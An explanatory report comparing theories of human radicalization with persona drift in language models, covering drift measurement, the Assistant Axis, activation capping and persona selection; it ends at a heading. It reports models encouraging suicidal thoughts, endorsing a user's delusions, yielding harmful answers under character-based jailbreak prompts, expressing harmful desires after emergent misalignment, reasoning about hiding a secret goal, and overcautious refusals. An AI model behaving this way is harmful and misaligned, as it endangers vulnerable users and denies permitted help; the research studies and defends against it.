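# Psychological models of radicalization and whether they describe persona drift in language models

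## What radicalization and persona drift are, and what a shared mechanism would require

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to hold extreme political opinions or to take part in illegal or violent political action. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also change for the worse, over minutes or hours. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, moved away from its usual helpful manner while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, and ended up encouraging thoughts of suicide. Researchers call such a shift away from a model's usual manner persona drift. It can be compared to a person's slide into extremism, which psychologists have several detailed theories to explain. It is much less clear whether any of those theories describes what happens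 in the model, since two processes can look alike without sharing any causes.

This report is about changes in the model. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (2026), a review in *Personality and Social Psychology Review*, covers the separate subject of how AI systems may help to radicalize their users.

### The word and its critics

The current use of "radicalization" dates from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. McCauley and Moskalenko recount in *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017) that American security officials wanted to know what comes before a terrorist attack so they could prevent the next one, and "radicalization" became the word for it. The word has never had one agreed meaning. In *The trouble with radicalization* (2013), Neumann finds that the main division is between definitions that stress extremist beliefs and those that stress extremist behaviour.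 The psychologist Randy Borum reserves the word for the development of extremist beliefs and treats involvement in violence as a separate matter. The US Department of Homeland Security's definition of a violent extremist includes people who support ideological violence as well as those who commit it.

Critics have complained since about 2010 that using "radicalization" for both ideas and acts makes it look as if the ideas produce the acts. Most people with radical opinions never do anything violent, and John Horgan, who studies the psychology of terrorism, adds that some people who take part in violence had no radical beliefs beforehand. Hafez and Mullins, whose 2015 paper McCauley and Moskalenko review, also dispute the word "process", arguing that case histories don't show the orderly, linear progression it implies.

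The evidence is also skewed toward people who became violent. Hilary Pilkington points out that researchers understandably give them priority. Most studies start from known offenders and look back for what they had in common. Gartenstein-Ross and Grossman did this with 117 home-grown jihadist terrorists from the US and UK, and found that the strongest common factor was political grievance, ahead of religious belief. But they recognized that many peaceful Muslims may feel the same grievance. Even a factor found in every terrorist's past explains little if it is just as common among people who never became violent.

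Studies with a comparison group are rare. Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists with 28 radicals who had not turned to violence, and found many of the supposed causes in both groups: some exclusion from society, distrust of government, hatred of foreign policy and often an identity crisis. The terrorists differed in their loathing of Western society and their shallower understanding of Islam. The comparison is useful, but the sample is small and comes from one kind of movement.

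Four proposed mechanisms of radicalization could be compared with language models. Fathali Moghaddam's staircase model (2005) describes the path to terrorism as a climb from a ground floor of perceived injustice through five narrowing floors, which a person must cross in order. In Arie Kruglanski's significance-quest theory, the motive is a desire "to matter, to be someone, to have respect". Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group, person or cause in which the personal self stays active. In the slippery-slope account, people move to terrorism through a series of increasingly radical acts.

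### How a model gets a persona, and loses it

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and forum threads. They do this by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why this training teaches the model more than word statistics. They gave an early-stage Claude model the start of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, the model needs some representation of what both characters want. The paper uses the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to write in this way.

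Turning such a predictor into a chatbot takes little work. One early method was to show the model fourteen sample conversations between a user and a helpful "Assistant", add a new question, and let it write the Assistant's next line. This makes helpful continuations more probable without changing the weights. Developers now also adjust the weights, in a second phase called post-training, so that the Assistant's replies better fit their preferences. The result is the Assistant persona, the helpful character that the model writes as by default. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant is still a character after post-training, somewhat like one in a story, but they are unsure how complete that picture is.

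The context is all the text a model reads when it produces its next words: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and its own earlier replies. A conversation changes the context but not the weights. If a model uses something from message three at message thirty, that is because the text of message three is still in the context. A new conversation starts without that text, unless the product copies notes from old ones, whereas people are still affected by an experience after it ends. If someone pastes in thirty messages that were never exchanged, the model will respond as if they had been, because the text is its only record of earlier messages.

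Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The weights stay fixed from one word to the next, while the activations depend on the context. Researchers can record activations and can often identify a trait with a direction in them, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases that goes with the trait. They can also change the activations. Marks and colleagues cite work that found internal features active on text where humans are being sarcastic or secretive; injecting those features into the activations made the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues is a direction that separates the default Assistant from other characters.

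Persona drift is movement of a model's behaviour away from its default or assigned persona during use. This definition combines two that researchers use separately. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines drift as progressive divergence from an assigned role, while *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines it as gradual movement away from the personality that the provider specified. The two kinds of drift can run in opposite directions, as when a model told to play a surly pirate gradually becomes polite and helpful, moving away from its role but towards its default. Only drift away from the helpful default resembles radicalization. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift, to varying degrees, in 23 models from ten organizations.

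Two other kinds of change are easy to confuse with drift. One is the instructed role. Lu and colleagues include among the sources of drift a single prompt that pushes the model into bad behaviour, alongside users who escalate slowly and conversations that go wrong because of their content. For a comparison with radicalization it makes sense to leave the single prompt out. A model that plays an extremist on request has followed an instruction, and there is no gradual process to explain. (The line blurs when a requested character starts doing things nobody requested. That excess does count as drift.)

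Further training can also change a persona. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also expressed desires to harm humans in contexts unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Because the training changed the weights, the new behaviour appears in new conversations. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models before and after such training and found that a "toxic persona" feature in the activations controlled the effect most strongly. Training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the effect. Human radicalization can come about through encounters with other people, like drift, and can outlast those encounters, like the effects of training.

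### What would make two mechanisms the same

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In one of their examples, a nerve cell signals another by releasing molecules, which cross the space between the cells and bind to receptors, changing the second cell's voltage. If such a sequence is written as A → B → C, the arrows represent the explanation, which is how each stage brings about the next. They call a description a sketch when it has gaps, meaning arrows that nobody can fill in.

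By this standard, a fair number of radicalization theories are sketches. McCauley and Moskalenko object that a well-known stage model by two New York police analysts explains little about how people move from accepting an ideology to acting on it, the step everyone most wants explained. This limits what any comparison can show, because a language model may match a human theory that is wrong about humans.

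The physical difference between brains and computer chips doesn't by itself rule out a shared mechanism. Machamer and colleagues allow that the same abstract scheme can exist in living tissue and in a machine. For example, a program that works out the order of a protein's building blocks from a stretch of DNA follows the scheme of protein synthesis, although the running program is physically a very different mechanism. The pattern of causes has to match. A description as vague as "pressure builds until something gives" would fit a kettle as well as a terrorist or a chatbot, so the pattern must be described in enough detail that the description could turn out false.

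The parts of a proposed mechanism must also actually do the job, not just be capable of it. In 1954 James Watson suggested that RNA puts the building blocks of proteins in order because different blocks fit into differently shaped holes in the RNA. The mechanism was workable, but biologists then found that the RNA in question was very similar across species whose DNA differed a great deal, so its holes could hardly account for their different proteins.

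Showing that a proposed mechanism is real, and not just plausible, requires intervening on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many philosophers of mechanism hold that one thing causes another if intervening to change the first also changes the second. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes testing a proposed mechanism this way, by altering its parts one at a time to see what each contributes. Language models are unusually well suited to this method because an experimenter can run the same conversation a thousand times with one thing changed, which nobody can do with years of a person's life.

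The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses three terms from John Maynard Keynes that help separate what is known about a comparison from what isn't. The positive analogy is the set of points on which two things are known to agree, the negative analogy is the set on which they are known to differ, and the neutral analogy is the set that is still open. Radicalization and persona drift agree in that both can be gradual, can happen through exchanges with others, and can end in support for harm. They differ in that a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. The most important open question here is whether anything in the model plays the role that humiliation or a need for respect plays in a person.

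Counting similarities won't show whether two cases share a mechanism. In Peter Achinstein's counterexample, "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but swans of one colour flocking together gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to cluster. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore held that in a good analogy, the relations within the better-known case are causal, and nobody has shown that its essential properties or causes are missing from the other case. According to the encyclopedia entry, her causal condition is too strict for science in general. Benjamin Franklin, for example, guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning from a list of twelve resemblances between lightning and laboratory electricity, without knowing a causal link. But he offered this as a guess and called for an experiment to test it, whereas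 a claim that two mechanisms are the same is entirely a claim about causes.

Each theory of radicalization can then get one of three verdicts.

A *mechanistic counterpart* is a process in the model with the same causal parts, in the same order, as the human one. To show that one exists, researchers would have to find something in the model that matches each part the theory names. They would then have to change the middle part while keeping the input the same, and get the result the theory predicts for people.

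A *learned imitation* is a human-like pattern that a model produces because its training text contains that pattern. An author can write about a humiliated man's revenge without feeling humiliated. The sign of imitation is that the pattern changes when the model is trained on different stories or cued with a different genre. Knowing the human pattern still helps to predict the model's behaviour.

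A *loose metaphor* is a likeness in description only. To be more than that, a radicalization theory must predict something about persona drift that simpler accounts don't, and several simpler accounts are plausible. The model may be reacting mainly to the latest message. Lu and colleagues found that this message predicts the model's position on the Assistant Axis far better than it predicts the change from the previous reply. The opening instructions may also lose influence as other text accumulates, a hypothesis that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports. A third possibility is that the model is going along with the user.

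A model could both imitate human radicalization and have an internal counterpart to it. If predicting humiliated characters well requires an internal state that functions like humiliation, the model could learn the human causal chain from text. Learning the behavior from text therefore doesn't rule out a counterpart, but showing that the causal chain exists inside the model requires separate evidence.

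### An insulted chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a customer repeatedly insults a telephone company's support chatbot. The bot apologizes in each of its first nineteen replies. In the twentieth, it calls the customer an idiot and refuses to help.

Significance-quest theory would explain the bot's outburst as an attempt to win back some standing after insults took away respect and the loss hurt. To test whether the bot has a counterpart to this process, researchers could look for the felt loss. They could extract a direction from the model's activations on stories in which characters suffer humiliation, then check whether the bot's activations move along it as the insults accumulate and before the outburst. If they find no such movement, the claim of a counterpart lacks evidence for the step that connects the insults to the hostility.

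If they do find this direction, the next step is to keep activations along it low while leaving every insult in the context. The bot should stop being hostile but still be able to report correctly that the customer was rude. Adding the same direction in a friendly conversation should produce some hostility. However, the direction must represent something other than hostility itself. If injecting sarcasm produces sarcasm, that shows the last step in the chain can be manipulated, but not what normally causes it. A result from Lu and colleagues has the same limit. They kept activations from falling below a set value on the Assistant Axis, and harmful replies to role-play prompts became much rarer. This shows that the model's position on the axis affects harm, but not whether anything like a slight or a need changes that position.

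If the bot is only matching the tone of the latest message, deleting the first eighteen insults should make no difference, and one polite message should make it polite again. If it stays hostile after the customer turns polite, that would be evidence against this simplest explanation, but it wouldn't prove that the bot has a counterpart to a human grudge. A real grudge might yield to an apology and not to a change of subject, but a good imitation would do the same, since stories are full of apologies. Behaviour alone can't distinguish the two, which is why the intervention on the middle part is so important.

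Imitation looks like the better first guess for a bot like this. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models express distress after repeated requests for harmful content, and they know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward this. They suggest that the model is predicting what a human in the Assistant's position would express. Another of their examples is harder to dismiss as mere style. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seems to be worse when it does. This is only an association, since the panic may worsen the play or bad play may prompt the panicky text.

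## How persona drift is measured and what drives it

The simplest way to detect persona drift is to ask a model the same question before a conversation and again later, then compare the answers. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, turn the comparison into a number. They use an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $E(A_0)$ is the list for the first answer and $E(A_t)$ is the list for the answer after turn $t$, then

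$$\text{drift} = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0),\, E(A_t)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a model that gives the same answer twice gets a drift score of 0. The score rises as the answers move apart in meaning, but it doesn't measure how the meaning changed, so a character that has become kinder could score the same as one that has become cruel. Telling those cases apart requires reading the answers, and in most of this research another language model does that using a scoring guide.

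Asking the question can also change the conversation, since the question and its answer become part of the context. Researchers avoid this by asking it in a copy of the conversation so far, then discarding the copy.

### When an assigned role wears off

Much of the early research studied roles that a developer assigns in the system prompt, the instructions at the top of the context. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues had copies of Meta's Llama 2 70B talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that the model drifted significantly within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Li and colleagues suspected that attention decay caused the drift. Attention determines how much each earlier piece of text counts towards a language model's next word, and the system prompt gets a smaller share of it as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues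 also proposed guaranteeing the system prompt a minimum share of attention, however long the conversation gets.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) followed seven newer models through conversations of more than 100 rounds, longer than almost any real conversation. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, starting before the first message, and asked the same test questions at each.

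The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and they faded more when the user wanted ordinary help. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's traits and towards the answers that the same models give with no role. The wording also became less distinctive. By the last round, a pattern-finding program found 41% fewer differences between the characters' replies and the default ones. All the conversations were short enough for the models to read at once, so the role description was still in the context, but it had less effect.

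This kind of drift made the models safer. At the start, a model playing a character was more likely to answer dangerous questions than the same model without a role, and its refusals rose as the character faded. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, began by answering in Lestat's voice when asked about killing someone painfully. After 102 rounds of interview it refused. (The interviews also made the models overcautious. Playing a different character, Gemma ended up refusing to explain how to stage a massacre for a television show.)

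If models drift because their instructions lose influence, repeating the instructions should slow the drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested this with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models. Each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average symptom rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end of the conversation.

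Inserting the full role description again slowed the later part of this decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22–27%. The researchers removed each reminder after a single reply, which may be why these effects look like weak support for the attention explanation. When they reinserted the full description on a fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over the stretches that contained a reminder and fell by 5.2 over the stretches that didn't. The stretches without a reminder include the steep drop at the start, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if a recent instruction influences the model much more than a distant one.

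The most effective reminder was a specific correction of two to four sentences, written by a separate model that compared the student's latest behaviour with the behaviour at the first rating. It slowed the decline by 87%. So it helps to put an instruction near the end of the context, and it seems to help more if the instruction describes what is missing. Attention decay is a plausible cause of the decline, but the study didn't measure attention, and the results fit other causes too. For example, a model's trained habit of giving agreeable, socially expected replies might weaken a role that calls for something else.

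Luo and Laban found that some apparent personality changes in conversations between two models occur because a model can lose track of which lines are its own. It may then start to mirror its partner. They relabelled the history given to each model, marking its own lines "self" and the other model's lines "partner", without changing the wording or order. Drift fell in all three models they tested, and the mirroring disappeared.

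### Long coding sessions and the default Assistant

In most of these experiments the model ends up in its default persona, so they don't show that a model will leave it. *ContextEcho* tests the default persona directly. It uses 57 recordings of real work with two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, in which a model reads files, runs commands and revises programs for hours. At various points the researchers copied the session and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. Models tend to say in a fresh chat that they don't have preferences, but after a long session some answered "Python" and gave their reasons.

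A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the Assistant). The researchers subtracted the score after the real session from the score after the same amount of meaningless filler text. This gap shows the effect of the session's content, since a long context of any kind might disturb a model. On simple factual questions, such as what seven times eight is, 21 of the 22 models tested had no gap.

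After one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3 points. The gap varied widely even within one company. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models vary just as much. In results added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of any model, at 1.20, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01. Claude wrote the replies in the session that all 23 models read, so a model from another company was continuing a transcript in Claude's voice. It may have been picking up Claude's manner instead of losing its own.

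The gap appears early and then stays roughly level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after one agent step, meaning a single action such as running a command. Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five steps and 0.68 after 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap shrank slightly from the early part of a session to the late part. The researchers also tried shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects, and these moved the model about as much as the real history did. It seems to be enough that the context contains real work of this kind, whatever happened in it and in whatever order. (Order is central to the staircase model, so the section on that theory returns to whether a model's path matters.)

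When a coding session grows too long, the tool replaces the older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. *ContextEcho* measured the gap before and after 169 compactions and found an average change of −0.03 points, within the ±0.08 range that the researchers had chosen beforehand to count as no meaningful change. This doesn't fit an account in which drift simply builds up with the amount of text. The summary may have much the same effect as the text it replaces because it still describes real work.

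A short reminder had a much larger effect, raising Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. It consisted of a statement about being an AI assistant and an example of a suitably brief answer. The gain is less impressive because the reminder included the claim that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly dictates the right answer to a question about its favourite language. An exchange about converting units, which didn't mention personas, raised the score to 2.00, so part of the benefit apparently comes from any fresh, orderly exchange.

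The measured size of the effect also depends on the judge. Across all sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.17 points according to the main judge and −0.12 according to another, which rated answers after real work as slightly *more* Assistant-like. The judges agreed on which models drift more than others. A simple count of features such as hedging phrases, expressions of liking and answer length, made without a judge, also showed a shift. The change of manner is therefore probably real in the models that show it most, but its average size is uncertain. It is only a change of manner. Admitting to liking Python doesn't make a model dangerous, and these sessions didn't test whether any model had become so.

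### When two models talk

Theories of radicalization give other people a large role, so it matters how much a conversation partner can move a model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model supporting a position and the other opposing it. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a region of the embedding space that was characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. The paper calls these regions attractors. It also mentions a better-known case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in symbols.

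The researchers then paired different models. Let $s_A$ be the point where model A ends up when it debates itself, $s_B$ the same for model B, and $m_A$ the point where A ends up when it debates B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

This is the fraction of the way A has moved along the line from its own usual endpoint to its partner's. A value of 0 means A didn't move towards its partner, and 1 means it went all the way. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average, 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, 0.27. On average, two paired models finished 24% closer together than their separate endpoints were. They also moved a long way in directions unrelated to that line, so the partner's usual behaviour explains only part of where a model ends up.

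A conversation partner can clearly change a model's style, but two models that disagree don't reliably radicalize each other, at least over 20 turns. Claude Haiku comments a lot on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. Partners of GPT-4o mini became more flattering. Opinions changed less predictably. After each turn the models filled in a questionnaire about their own position on the topic, and their answers showed no general move towards extremes. When models discussed a topic without assigned sides, each settled on its own position. In debates between different models, several moved towards the middle, GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it, and Grok 4.1 held a strong position throughout.

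### Finding the Assistant inside the network

All of these methods start from what a model writes. Lu and colleagues instead looked at the activations of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to find out whether some measurable quantity inside the network corresponds to the model acting as the Assistant.

1. With the help of a Claude model, they drew up 275 roles, from gamer to oracle to hive, and wrote five instructions for each that tell a model to play it.
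2. Under each instruction, the model answered 240 questions on which characters would differ, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This made 1,200 answers per role.
3. A judge model sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers dropped those in which it hadn't.
4. They averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining answers. A network processes text in a stack of layers, each with its own activations, and for most of the analysis they used a layer in the middle. The average is a long list of numbers called a role vector.
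5. They did the same for the default Assistant, using the same questions with either no instruction or one that told the model to answer as itself.

The averaging matters because activations also reflect the subject and grammar of each sentence. Across a thousand answers to the same questions, most of these effects are common to all the roles, and the remaining differences relate to the character.

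The researchers then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to roles such as consultant and reviewer. The default Assistant lay almost at the end with the consultants. On the other main directions it lay somewhere in the middle. Nobody had told the method to look for the Assistant, so the result suggests that likeness to the Assistant is the biggest difference between the characters these models can play. (How a model comes to contain so many characters is a matter for the next section.)

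The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simpler calculation, a difference of two averages:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation of the default Assistant, and $\bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average of all the role vectors in which the model fully played its part. The vector $v$ points from the typical character towards the Assistant and is close to the main direction from the principal component analysis. Projecting a model's current activations onto $v$ gives its position on the axis at that moment. A high value means the model is in its Assistant mode, and a low value means it is nearer to the other characters.

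To see whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the models wrote. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant had the opposite effect and made the models harder to misuse. The researchers tested this with attack prompts that give a model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers in 65–89% of cases, compared with at most 4.5% when the same requests came without a character. Steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate significantly, mostly because the models gave harmless answers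 rather than refusing.

### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tracked a model's position through conversations in which nobody was attacking it. They had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user. Each simulated user held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. The tested model had no system prompt.

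In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations they moved much further towards the other characters. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users, so it doesn't come from the quirks of one pairing. The researchers also grouped the individual user messages by their effect. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the model near the Assistant. Four kinds of message moved it away:

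- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- demanding to know what its experience is like
- asking for text in a distinctive personal voice
- confiding something painful

The original version of the attention decay explanation can't account for this result, because there was no system prompt. A better guess is that some messages call for a reply that the Assistant character isn't well suited to give. A request for a checklist is addressed to a helpful assistant, but someone who describes their trembling hands in a pottery class is speaking as they might to a friend, so the likely next line is what a friend would say. Lu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, and their users were simulated, although people checked that the transcripts sounded natural.

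Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models near the Assistant, while *ContextEcho* found drift in coding sessions, but the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded the model's position while it replied to coding questions. *ContextEcho* interrupted the work to ask a personal question, and a model has little occasion to reveal a favourite book while fixing a program. The comparison also shows that a model can't be described simply as more or less prone to drift. Llama 3.3 70B had practically no gap in *ContextEcho*, yet it ended up encouraging thoughts of suicide in the conversation with a distressed user.

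### Distance from the Assistant and harm

Lu and colleagues tested whether the model gives more harmful answers when it moves away from the Assistant. They combined the 275 roles with ten innocent questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, measured the model's position on the axis in each, and followed every opening with each of 440 harmful requests. The further the model was from the Assistant in the opening, the more often it answered the next request harmfully. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

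Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Leaving that end makes harm possible, but whether harm follows depends largely on which character the model takes on. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model playing the demon gave harmful answers more often, so distance from the Assistant does not measure harm. Similarly, people who abandon a conventional life may join a monastery or an armed group.

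These tests used roles assigned by instruction and lasted two turns, so they don't show how often *gradual* drift leads to harm. The evidence on gradual drift consists of individual conversations. In one, a simulated user pressed Qwen about whether it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, and its position on the axis fell as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality," and praised the user as a pioneer. Such cases show that gradual drift can lead to harm, but not how often it does, because the researchers designed the conversations to provoke trouble.

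Drift can also reverse without special measures. Lu and colleagues used an attack prompt to make Qwen play a character who trades in inside information. Qwen started far from the Assistant and gave unethical advice. Then the user asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research. As Qwen answered them, its position moved back into the Assistant's range. In half of the reruns, it refused the next harmful request, even though the attack prompt was still in the context.

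### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues call their method for keeping a model within the Assistant's range activation capping. At chosen layers, it replaces the activations $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's current position on it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above $\tau$, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise the position to $\tau$.

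Suppose that a network had only two activations, with $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $\tau = 3$. If the current activations are $h = (1,\ 0.5)$, the position on the axis is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1$. This is 2 too low, so the formula adds $2v = (1.2,\ 1.6)$ and gives $(2.2,\ 2.1)$. The new position is $0.6 \times 2.2 + 0.8 \times 2.1 = 3$, as required. The component at right angles to the axis, along $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, is 0.5 both before and after. The intervention leaves that part alone, which is why a model can go on talking about the same subject while capping holds its persona in place. (The name is a little confusing, as the method sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls the same operation a floor and keeps "cap" for a maximum.)

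Lu and colleagues got the best results when they set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 answers that the models had given in and out of character. That percentile is close to the default Assistant's average. Capping a single layer did too little. The best settings covered eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the network.

With these settings, harmful answers to the persona-based attack prompts fell by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings by comparing many on these same kinds of test, so the 60% figure may somewhat overstate the benefit. They then replayed the troubling conversations with capping on, using the same user messages. Qwen no longer endorsed the user's delusions about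 AI consciousness, and Llama identified the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress.

Because the user's side of the replayed conversations stayed the same, the replays are good evidence that capping made the difference. But the axis doesn't account for every kind of drift. *ContextEcho* took Qwen 3 32B after a long coding session and pushed its activations back towards the Assistant. The model's position on the axis recovered, but its answers to the personal questions didn't become more Assistant-like, and their scores fell slightly. This may be because the experiment added a fixed amount at one middle layer, while Lu and colleagues capped activations at eight later layers of the same model. Or how a model talks about its preferences may depend on something other than the Assistant Axis.

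### Newer models

The models Lu and colleagues tested, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, were not among the most capable at the time and are now well behind the best. They also answered directly, whereas many newer models write out their reasoning first. Later studies have more often adopted the method than repeated the drift experiments. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis from 40 neutral prompts that either an assistant or a character, such as a talking dog called Poppy, could plausibly answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* applies capping to a model's written reasoning to discourage the model from gaming its tasks. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests for one kind of drift from a chatbot's replies, without examining the model's internals. A second model plays a user who seeks a personal bond with the chatbot for up to 12 turns, and a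 score after each turn records how far the chatbot goes along.

For the newest models, most of the evidence comes from observing their behaviour. *ContextEcho* shows that Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 still behave very differently from one another. Measuring their positions on an Assistant Axis would require access to their activations, which the companies that run them don't offer to the public.

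## How imitating human text could produce radical-sounding personas

A language model can play a demon or a consultant because people have written a great deal about both. Marks and colleagues build on this fact in their theory of how chatbots work, which they call the persona selection model. They hold that during pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns from ordinary text to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines its personality, beliefs and preferences. Chatbot users mostly deal with that character, so the way to predict the chatbot's behavior is to ask what the character would do. If this is right, a chatbot could sound radicalized without undergoing anything like radicalization, because its training text includes people who sound that way.

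The idea existed before it had this name, and Marks and colleagues don't claim it as their own. The pseudonymous writer Janus proposed in the essay "Simulators" (2022) that a text predictor is a simulator that can run many characters but isn't any of them. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles, and compared a chatbot to a player of twenty questions who doesn't choose an object at the start and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argued in "the void" (2025) that developers asked models to play an AI assistant when no such character existed in text, and told them too little about who it was.

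### The evidence for persona selection

Some of the evidence that language models imitate human text comes from remarks that nobody would train a chatbot to make. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Rewarding helpful answers wouldn't teach a model to mention a blazer, but imitating human text could, since a human shopkeeper might well wear one.

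Language models can also imitate fictional AIs. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's written reasoning, which mentioned being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The opening called for a secret goal, and the model took on a briefly sketched, radical-sounding persona by supplying the goal that such texts usually contain.

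The theory also accounts for some odd effects of further training. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. A 19th-century speaker is more likely than a modern one to use those bird names, so training on them made the Assistant more like that speaker. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in the same way.

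Post-trained models largely reuse internal representations learned in pretraining. The "toxic persona" feature that controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and the Assistant Axis exists in models before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked directions for traits such as evil across 17 training checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, and found that they appear early and stay stable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can detect emotion in a model's activations as well before post-training as after it. So a model probably has the representations needed to portray an angry or humiliated character before it is trained as an assistant. But detecting an emotion in the activations doesn't show that the emotion drives what the model writes.

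Marks and colleagues caution that reused features may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, in which case the published findings would make reuse look more complete than it is.

### Whether anything beyond the persona has aims

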